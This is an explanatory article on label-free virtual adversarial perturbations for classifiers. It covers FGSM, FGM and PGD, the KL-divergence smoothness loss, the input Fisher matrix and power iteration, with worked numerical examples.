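# Label-free adversarial perturbations based on the smoothness of a model's output distribution

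## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does the label do in making one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to damage the model's prediction as much as possible. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the perturbation is a faint pattern added to the pixel values. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model assigns it to a wrong class. Researchers compute these perturbations to learn how a model fails. They also train models on perturbed inputs, which can improve both accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack.

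The usual methods need the input's correct label. Label-free methods choose the perturbation using only the model's outputs. The best known is the virtual adversarial perturbation, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used in *Virtual Adversarial Training* to train classifiers partly on unlabelled data.

### Classifiers and their output distributions

A classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of numbers (for an image, the pixel values), and it returns a probability for each possible label y. These probabilities together are the model's output distribution, written p(y|x). A neural network computes it in two stages. First the layers of the network produce one unrestricted number per class, the logit of that class. Then the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

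$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph its logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the cat probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Suppose a slight change to the pixels moves the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
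|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.331 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.547 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.122 |

The network's prediction is the label with the highest probability, so it has gone from cat to dog.

### How small is small

A perturbation r changes the input x to x + r. Researchers usually fix a radius ε, the largest size r may have, and measure size with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the common choices. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so limiting it to ε lets every pixel change by up to ε and doesn't limit how many pixels change.

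The choice of measure affects which changes count as small. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L∞ size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both. The first change is therefore smaller under L∞ but larger under L2. Carlini and Wagner note that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so a radius is a convention about what counts as the same picture.

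### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect and gave the name "adversarial example" to the altered input x + r. They started from an image and a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would make the network output l. That problem is hard to solve directly. They therefore minimised a weighted sum,

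$$c\,\|r\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l),$$

while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. A standard optimiser, L-BFGS, did the minimising, and a search over the weight c then located the shortest perturbation that still worked.

On handwritten digits, the network classified none of these examples correctly, though it still classified 51% of images correctly under much larger random noise. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size in causing errors. Networks with other architectures or other training data often misclassified the same altered images. The method was slow because each image required its own optimisation run, which made it impractical to train on many adversarial examples.

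### Measuring the damage

To speak of the most damaging change one needs a number for damage. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy. Given a target distribution q and an output distribution p, it is

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k .$$

When the target is a known label, q is "one-hot", meaning it has a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy then reduces to a single term, −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label. If the photograph in the example does show a cat, the change raises the loss from −log 0.665 = 0.41 to −log 0.331 = 1.11 (with natural logarithms).

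The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p is from another, p′:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k} .$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With the "before" column of the table as p and the "after" column as p′, the terms for cat, dog and fox are 0.463, −0.197 and −0.027, which sum to a divergence of 0.239. Swapping the two columns gives 0.245, so the order of the arguments matters and the KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense.

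Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from q to p plus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. A one-hot label has zero entropy, so the cross-entropy loss for a labelled example equals the KL divergence from the label to the model's output.

### FGM, FGSM and PGD

Given a loss J(x, y), an attack becomes an optimisation problem. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) states it in the form that most of the literature uses: find the perturbation r within the radius that maximises J(x + r, y), where y is the true label. An exact or approximate solution is a label-based perturbation.

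The fast way of solving it came from an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. This rise grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the rise is about 10.5, far more than the gap between logits in the cat example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the output by about 0.03.

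If the loss is nearly linear around x, its gradient g (the list of its slopes with respect to each input value) is all that an attacker needs. To first order, J(x + r, y) equals J(x, y) plus the inner product of g and r, and the best r within the radius has a simple form. For the L2 norm it points along the gradient and has length ε. This is the fast gradient method, FGM:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x, y).$$

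For the L∞ norm the best choice spends the whole budget on every coordinate and keeps only the signs. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$r = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

FGSM and FGM each need only one gradient, which is computed by backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network. FGSM is older, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presents FGM as a generalisation of it to the L2 norm.

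The crude approximation works well. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, to change how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified a photograph from the ImageNet collection. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25. A simple softmax classifier then had an error rate of 99.9%, and a stronger "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The larger ε makes the alteration much more visible, though people can still read the digits.

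Real networks are not exactly linear, and a single long step can overshoot or miss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard strong attack. On MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, starting from a random point in the region. Forty such steps could move a pixel by up to 0.4, so the projection is needed to keep it within the radius.

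Short uphill steps are not guaranteed to reach the top of a complicated surface, so Mądry and colleagues also tested how good the resulting maxima are. For each of several test images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated higher peak.

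Taking more steps can make an attack more effective against the network it was designed for but less effective against other networks. When Dong and colleagues attacked the image network Inception v3 with full access to it, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and an iterative version succeeded on 100%. When they fed the same altered images to a different network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% and the iterative version on 22.8%. One-step methods are weak attacks by current standards, but *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) still describes FGM as highly effective against models that were not trained for robustness.

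### Where the label enters

The label y stands inside the loss in all of these formulas, and later work has kept it there: *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still writes FGSM with the symbol y_true. What the label does becomes visible when one writes out the gradient of the cross-entropy. Let h be the one-hot label. Then

$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = \sum_k (p_k - h_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weights that depend on the label. In the example, with the original photograph and the label "cat", the weights on the cat, dog and fox logits are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a step along the gradient tends to lower the cat logit and raise the other two. With the same model, photograph and radius but the label "dog", the weights are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, so the step tends to lower the dog logit and raise mainly the cat logit.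 If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog", the attack will therefore usually make the correct answer more probable.

In a targeted attack, the kind that Szegedy and colleagues began with, the attacker chooses a wrong class and lowers the loss on it, so the sign in front of the gradient changes from plus to minus. This attack still needs a label, and someone has to know the correct class to know that the chosen one is wrong.

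### Inputs without labels

Needing labels is not a problem for someone attacking a trained classifier on a test set, because test sets come with labels. It becomes a problem when training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a maxout network on FGSM examples alongside ordinary ones cut its error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A method that improves ordinary accuracy is worth applying to as much data as possible, but most data has no labels, because photographs and text are easy to collect and labelling them usually takes a person's time.

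Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled data together. The labelled set is usually small and pairs each input with its correct answer, while the unlabelled set is usually much larger and contains only inputs. For example, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled training examples and 50,000 unlabelled ones. It also used Reuters news articles, of which 15,564 were labelled and 668,640 were unlabelled, or about 43 unlabelled articles for each labelled one.

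Training against label-based perturbations can use only the labelled part of the data because, as Miyato and colleagues explain, the perturbation is meant to maximise a loss that includes the label. On the film reviews, this training eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations. Resistance kept improving on the labelled reviews, but the improvement stopped carrying over to new ones.

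Miyato, Maeda and colleagues describe the ideal perturbation r as the one that maximises the divergence between the true distribution of labels for x, q(y|x), and the model's output at x + r. Since q is unknown, the one-hot label h replaces it for a labelled input, which gives FGM or FGSM. For an unlabelled input, the model still supplies its probabilities and the gradients of its logits, but without h the weights on those gradients are undefined and there is no label-based objective to maximise.

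## How can the model's own output stand in for the label?

An unlabelled input has no one-hot label to stand in for the unknown true label distribution q(y|x), but the model already assigns a probability to every label. Miyato and colleagues put those probabilities, the model's current output p(y|x), in the place of q(y|x). They then look for the r within the radius that maximises

$$D\big[p(y\mid x),\; p(y\mid x+r)\big],$$

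where D is any non-negative measure of the divergence between two distributions. This perturbation moves the output as far as possible from where it was, whether or not it was right.

The argument for replacing the true label distribution q with the model's output distribution p is that p comes close to q when there are many labelled training examples. This argument is weaker in semi-supervised learning, where labelled examples are few and a half-trained model's output can be badly wrong.

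The word "virtual" refers to imaginary labels. For the photograph with probabilities 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, suppose someone drew labels at random in those proportions and computed the usual loss at x + r for each draw. The average loss would be

$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x+r) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big) + \text{entropy of } p(y\mid x).$$

Because the entropy does not depend on r, the perturbation that most increases the average loss on these virtual labels is the one that maximises the KL divergence, and it can be found without drawing any labels.

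### The definition

With the KL divergence as D, the virtual adversarial perturbation is

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big).$$

The smoothness loss at x is the value of that maximum:

$$S(x) = \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big).$$

The zero perturbation is always allowed and gives a divergence of zero, so S(x) is never negative. A low value means the output barely changes anywhere within the radius. Enlarging the radius never lowers S(x), so a smoothness loss is hard to interpret without its ε. If the pixel change that moved the photograph's prediction from cat to dog gives the largest divergence within the radius, the smoothness loss for that photograph is 0.239.

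This quantity is usually called "local distributional smoothness" (LDS), but its sign varies between papers. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, defined LDS as −S(x), so it is at most zero and higher means smoother. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues redefined it as S(x). They revert to the 2015 sign once, in an MNIST experiment with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which adds the average smoothness loss to the ordinary training loss. They report that the VAT-trained network had a higher average LDS than the baseline and conclude that it was smoother, which follows only under the 2015 sign.

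Later work is no more consistent. *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning* (2018) and *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) both use the minus sign, but the 2022 paper calls the result a negative measure of smoothness, which fits only the positive version. Anyone comparing published LDS values has to check each paper's formula first.

### Linear and logistic regression

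For most networks the maximum has no closed form, so an algorithm has to approximate it. Miyato and colleagues' 2015 paper gives formulas for two simple models, and these formulas show what the smoothness loss depends on.

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class. Its output distribution is a normal distribution with mean θᵀx, the weighted sum of the inputs, and a fixed variance σ². The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². A perturbation r moves the mean by θᵀr, so the divergence is (θᵀr)²/(2σ²). Among all r of length at most ε, the inner product θᵀr is largest in size when r points along θ or directly against it, and its size is then ε‖θ‖. Hence

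$$S(x) = \frac{\epsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a linear model with weights (3, 4), σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbations are (0.06, 0.08) and its negative. Each moves the mean by 0.5, which gives a smoothness loss of 0.125. The loss is the same at every input because a linear function is equally steep everywhere.

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for two classes. It passes the weighted sum through the function s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number into a probability. Write a for θᵀx, s for the probability at x, and t for θᵀr. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to t is s(a + t) − s(a), which is zero at t = 0. The second derivative there is s(1 − s). To second order the divergence is therefore ½s(1 − s)t², and maximising over r gives

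$$S(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(1-s)\,\epsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The new factor s(1 − s) depends on the input. It is 0.25 on the decision boundary, where the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and 0.0099 where the model gives one class a probability of 99%. With the same weights and radius as before, the second-order formula gives a smoothness loss of about 0.031 on the boundary and about 0.0012 at 99%. The exact values are 0.031 and 0.0015. The formula also gives the same divergence for steps of equal length towards and away from the boundary, but at 99% the exact divergence is 0.0015 for a step towards it and 0.0011 for a step away.

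The linear formula has the same form as L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of squared weights to the training loss to keep the weights small. The logistic formula differs because its value can fall as the weights grow. For an input at distance 1 from the decision boundary, with ε = 0.1 and the direction of the weight vector fixed, the smoothness loss rises from 0.0010 when the vector has length 1 to 0.0022 at length 2, then falls to 0.0010 at length 5 and 0.00003 at length 10. An L2 penalty would grow a hundredfold between lengths 1 and 10. The smoothness loss falls because the model becomes so confident that a step of 0.1 hardly changes its probabilities.

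### What the measure depends on

In both papers, Miyato and colleagues count it as an advantage that the smoothness loss does not depend on how the model is parametrised. S(x) is computed from the output distributions at x and at nearby points, so two sets of parameters that give the same output at every input have the same smoothness loss.

L2 regularisation lacks this property even for linear regression. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this by replacing each weight with a parameter whose cube equals it. The model can still make the same predictions, but an L2 penalty now applies to the cube roots of the weights. In the comparison of two linear models below, the smoothness losses are in units of ε²/(2σ²).

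| Measure | Model A, weights (8, 0) | Model B, weights (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on the weights | 64 | 50 |
| L2 penalty on their cube roots | 4 | 5.85 |
| Smoothness loss, either parametrisation | 64 | 50 |
| Smoothness loss, first input in units ten times smaller | 0.64 | 25.25 |
| Smoothness loss, radius in the L∞ norm | 64 | 100 |

Switching to cube roots reverses the L2 penalty's ranking of the two models but leaves the smoothness loss unchanged. A neural network's weights can also change without affecting its outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so it cannot change S(x), although it does change the size of the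 weights and how sharply the training loss curves around them.

Changing the parametrisation doesn't change the value of the loss, so the same model is still best under it. Training can still end at a different model, because gradient descent takes different steps under different parametrisations.

The last two rows of the table show where the invariance fails. If the first input is a length and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values become ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. The predictions are identical, but a step of size ε in the new units is a smaller physical change, and the ranking of A and B reverses. Dinh and colleagues make the same objection to judging any model by its input gradient. An invertible preprocessing step can change the relative size of the gradient at each point, so the gradient values mean little until the input space is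 fixed.

The objection applies to published VAT experiments. Miyato and colleagues whitened the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, before training on them. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance across the training set. A ball of radius ε around a whitened image corresponds to an ellipsoid around the original image, and the ellipsoid is longest in the directions where the training images vary most. A radius on whitened images is therefore not comparable with one on raw pixels.

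Changing the norm has a similar effect. Under the L∞ norm, the largest shift of the mean is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. B is then the less smooth model because its two inputs can push the mean in the same direction. Any fixed norm also excludes some changes that people would consider trivial. Dinh and colleagues cite a finding that shifting an image by one to four pixels can produce a large L2 difference, so a classifier can have a low smoothness loss at a photograph and still change its prediction when the image shifts slightly to the left.

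### Smooth but wrong

A classifier that returns the same probabilities for every input has a smoothness loss of exactly zero at every radius, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. The loss contains no information about which answers are correct, so minimising it alone would lead to a model of this kind.

Real networks start out close to this state. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tracked the smoothness of a small network on two artificial problems, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. The smoothness loss was close to zero at the start, because the untrained network gave nearly uniform probabilities around each input. It then rose quickly under ordinary training and slowly under VAT. The VAT-trained network ended with the lower test error, but they caution that a smooth model may not have a good decision boundary. L2 regularisation and other standard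 methods could make the network just as smooth by flattening its output everywhere, but this would make it less accurate.

The smoothness loss can also be low when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a two-class model gives a photograph of a cat a 99% probability of being a dog, and gives almost the same answer for everything nearby. The virtual labels are "dog" 99 times in 100, and the smoothness loss is as low as for a correct answer of the same confidence, even though the cross-entropy with the true label is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. The virtual adversarial perturbation reduces the probability of "dog" where possible, which makes the correct answer more likely.

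### Large changes and changed predictions

The smoothness loss measures how far the output probabilities move, but the prediction depends only on which probability is largest. The prediction can therefore stay the same after a large movement or change after a small one. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, relate the two through the margin, here the gap between the two highest probabilities. They were analysing a defence that adds random noise to images, but the argument holds for any pair of output distributions. The margin changes by at most twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2). The margin can therefore shrink by at most √(2·KL), and the top class cannot change as long as the KL divergence is below half the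 square of the original margin.

For the original cat photograph the margin is 0.42, so no change with a divergence below 0.088 can alter the prediction. The exact threshold is slightly higher. The change with the smallest divergence that produces a tie sets the two highest probabilities to their average and leaves the others alone, which costs

$$p_A \log\frac{2p_A}{p_A+p_B} + p_B\log\frac{2p_B}{p_A+p_B},$$

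where A and B are the two leading classes. This comes to 0.101 for the photograph.

| Cat, dog, fox before | Cat, dog, fox after | KL divergence | Exact threshold | Prediction changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.595 | 0.630 | No |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.331, 0.547, 0.122 | 0.239 | 0.101 | Yes |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | Yes |

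The divergence in the first row is more than 600 times that in the last, but only the change in the last row switches the prediction from cat to dog. Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a new prediction, because probability may have moved between other classes or the top class may have become more likely.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks and defences, lists the virtual adversarial method among the attacks but warns that the method is meant to make a model smooth through training, not to cause misclassification.

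### Other divergences, and the order of the arguments

The definition allows any divergence D, though Miyato and colleagues used the KL divergence in all their experiments. Cross-entropy would give the same perturbation but a different smoothness loss. A classifier that always assigned probability 1/3 to each of three classes would have a loss of 1.10 instead of zero.

VAT puts the original output first in the KL divergence, so each class is weighted by its probability before the change. This order follows from drawing the virtual labels at x. The reverse order is much more sensitive to probability appearing where there was almost none. If a two-class output goes from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.69 in VAT's order and 2.76 in reverse. For small changes the two orders agree to second order, which is why the photograph gave 0.239 in one order and 0.245 in the other.

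Results about robustness do not always use VAT's order. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a threshold below which the top class cannot change,

$$-\ln\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big),$$

but it applies to the divergence with the perturbed distribution first. For the photograph it is 0.108, close to the 0.101 in VAT's order. For the confident output in the first row of the last table, it is 1.57 against 0.63, so using it with VAT's divergence would wrongly rule out some changes of prediction. An earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), obtains a similar condition on the two largest probabilities from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case.

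The choice of divergence may not matter much for accuracy. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and replaced the KL divergence with the mean squared difference between the logits. Test accuracy was 83.54%, versus 82.46% with KL, a gain Terjék does not consider very significant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the divergence, because he drew the radius at random between 1 and 10 in the logit version and fixed it at 8 in the KL version. A drawback of the squared logit difference is that it counts adding the same number to every logit as a change, even though this leaves the probabilities the same.

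### The relation to a Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz condition is an older way to express that a function does not change too fast. A function is K-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. For the mean in linear regression, the smallest such K is ‖θ‖. The square root of the smoothness loss is then εK/(σ√2), so in this model either measure can be calculated from the other when ε and σ are known.

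Terjék shows that VAT becomes a special case of Lipschitz regularisation when the target Lipschitz constant K is zero, the worst perturbation always has the full length ε, and a true distance replaces the KL divergence. The Hellinger distance or the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence could serve as this distance.

Outside linear models, the two measures differ in scope. The smoothness loss covers only the ball around one input, while a Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, so a steep region anywhere, even far from any data, makes it large. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability can change by more than √(S(x)/2) within the ball, so a smoothness loss of 0.02 limits every change to 0.1. This guarantee requires the true maximum divergence. An approximate search can underestimate it, so a low computed value may mean that the search missed the worst direction.

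## How is the perturbation computed?

For a label-based attack, a single gradient at the clean input is enough to choose a direction. The same step fails for the virtual adversarial perturbation. Write D(r) for the KL divergence between the model's outputs at x and at x + r. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_r D(r) = \sum_k \big(p_k(x+r) - p_k(x)\big)\,\nabla z_k(x+r).$$

This gradient has the same form as the gradient of the cross-entropy, with the model's original probabilities in place of the one-hot label. At r = 0 the two sets of probabilities are equal, so every weight in the sum is zero and the gradient vanishes. FGM divides the gradient by its length, so here it would divide by zero.

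The divergence D is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, so the clean input is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Directions differ only in how fast D curves upwards as r grows. Miyato and colleagues introduced a method in 2015 that searches for the direction of greatest curvature, and they kept it in 2017.

### The second-order expansion

Since D and its gradient are both zero at r = 0, the first term of the Taylor expansion that survives is the quadratic one:

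$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\mathsf T} H r .$$

H is the Hessian of D at r = 0, the matrix of its second derivatives. It has one row and one column for each input value. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix like H can be chosen perpendicular to one another, so any r splits into components c₁, c₂, … along them, and

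$$r^{\mathsf T} H r = \lambda_1 c_1^2 + \lambda_2 c_2^2 + \dots$$

The squares of the components add up to the squared length of r, which may be at most ε². The sum is largest when all of that length lies along u₁, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Hence

$$r_{\text{vadv}} \approx \pm\,\epsilon\, u_1, \qquad S(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2 \lambda_1 .$$

The quadratic approximation has the same value for a perturbation and its negative, although the exact divergence and the effect on the prediction can differ. For logistic regression, H is s(1 − s)θθᵀ and its top eigenvalue is s(1 − s)‖θ‖², which gives the earlier formula for the smoothness loss.

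VAT multiplies the average smoothness loss by a weight α before adding it to the ordinary loss. For small radii ε, the smoothness loss scales with ε², so only the product αε² matters. Miyato and colleagues conclude that tuning both α and ε is redundant, and in their benchmark experiments they fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε. At larger radii the two settings have different effects.

### The input Fisher matrix

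The Hessian of a neural network's loss is usually complicated, but H has a simple form. Let J now stand for the Jacobian of the logits (not the loss, as before). This matrix has one row per class, and row k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the input. The gradient of D is then

$$\nabla_r D(r) = J(x+r)^{\mathsf T}\,\big(p(x+r) - p(x)\big).$$

Differentiating this product gives two terms. One contains the derivative of J, but it is multiplied by the difference between the two distributions, which is zero at r = 0. The other contains the derivative of p. For the softmax function, the derivative of p_k with respect to its own logit is p_k(1 − p_k), and with respect to another logit z_j it is −p_k p_j. These entries form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

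$$H = J^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}\big)\,J .$$

Only first derivatives of the network appear in this formula.

Consider a model with two inputs and three classes. At the input of interest its probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first logit has weights (2, 0), the second (0, 2) and the third (0, 0), so each of the first two logits depends on one input and the third depends on neither. Multiplying out gives

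$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.525 and 0.315, and its top eigenvector is about (0.752, −0.659). The model is therefore most sensitive when one of the first two logits rises and the other falls. Raising both together mostly takes probability from the third class, which already has little, so the quadratic form in the direction (0.707, 0.707) is only 0.32, about a fifth of its maximum.

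H is also known as the Fisher information matrix of the input. Fisher information measures how strongly the log-probability of an outcome responds to a parameter, and here the input plays the part of the parameter. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, write it as

$$G = \sum_y p_y\, g_y\, g_y^{\mathsf T}, \qquad g_y = \nabla_x\big(-\log p(y\mid x)\big),$$

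so g_y is the gradient of the loss that the model would have if y were the correct label. They add that this is not the same matrix as the one in Miyato and colleagues' 2015 paper.

A short calculation shows that the two are the same. From the formula for the cross-entropy gradient, g_y = Jᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y is the one-hot vector for class y. Substituting this into G leaves Jᵀ on the left, J on the right, and between them

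$$\sum_y p_y\,(p - e_y)(p - e_y)^{\mathsf T} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}.$$

So G equals H wherever the network is differentiable. In the three-class example, the gradients are (−1, 0.6), (1, −1.4) and (1, 0.6). Weighting the products of their components by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adding them gives 1, −0.6 and 0.84, the same entries as in H. Zhao and colleagues describe their matrix as exactly the Hessian of the KL divergence for very small changes, which is how Miyato and colleagues define H.

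Their remark doesn't hold for G, which includes every class, weighted by the model's own probability. It would hold for a matrix built from the true label alone, because that matrix is the single product g_y g_yᵀ, whose top eigenvector is the FGM direction. The two papers actually differ in how they multiply a vector by the matrix.

A further simplification does change the matrix. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to identify how a radio signal encodes its data, and uses virtual adversarial perturbations to create harder training examples. Its theoretical analysis takes the Fisher matrix to be proportional to JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the network's features. This leaves out the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ. If the features are the logits of the three-class example, JᵀJ is four times the identity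 matrix, so every direction is equally sensitive. Under the true H, one direction is almost five times as sensitive as another. The approximation is therefore unreliable when the probabilities determine which direction is worst.

### Power iteration

In principle a computer could build H and find its eigenvectors directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so H has 9.4 million entries. For a 224 × 224 colour image, H has 22.7 billion entries, which would take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. The time to find all the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values.

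Power iteration finds the top eigenvector using only products of H with a vector. It starts from a random vector d of length 1 and repeats

$$d \leftarrow \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|_2}.$$

Each multiplication scales the component of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The component along u₁ grows the most, so after rescaling it makes up a larger share of d. With two eigenvectors, each step multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by λ₂/λ₁, which is 0.206 in the example.

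The first multiplication turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.6), which rescales to (0.857, −0.514). The second gives (0.776, −0.630) after rescaling. The table shows how quickly the direction approaches the top eigenvector from this start and from a much worse one. A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide. The share of the maximum is dᵀHd divided by λ₁.

| Multiplications | Start (1, 0): cosine with u₁ | Share of maximum | Start (0.707, 0.707): cosine with u₁ | Share of maximum |
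|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.752 | 66% | 0.066 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.984 | 97% | 0.306 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 0.842 | 77% |
| 3 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.991 | 99% |

A starting vector exactly perpendicular to u₁ would never turn towards it. A random starting vector has essentially no chance of being exactly perpendicular, but one that is nearly perpendicular, like (0.707, 0.707) here, needs extra steps.

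### Multiplying by H without building it

The remaining problem is to compute Hd without H. By definition, H describes how the gradient of D changes as r moves away from zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a very short step ξd and compare the gradients at its two ends:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The gradient at zero drops out because it vanishes, so this finite difference costs only one gradient. The division by ξ is also unnecessary, since the next operation rescales the vector to length 1. The complete algorithm is short:

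```
input: x, radius ε, probe length ξ, number of iterations K

p ← p(y | x), held fixed
d ← random direction of length 1
repeat K times:
    q ← p(y | x + ξd)
    g ← gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the perturbation, at ξd
    d ← g / ‖g‖
return εd
```

In the three-class example with d = (1, 0) and ξ = 0.01, the first logit rises by 0.02, which moves the probabilities to about 0.505, 0.297 and 0.198. The first two probabilities change by 0.005 and −0.003, so the gradient is (0.010, −0.006). Dividing it by ξ gives the exact product (1, −0.6) to three decimal places.

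With K = 1, the perturbation closely resembles FGM's because both scale a single gradient to length ε. Here, though, the gradient is computed at a random point near the clean input instead of at the input itself, and the target is the model's own output. With K = 0, the algorithm returns a random direction, which is the perturbation used in random perturbation training (RPT).

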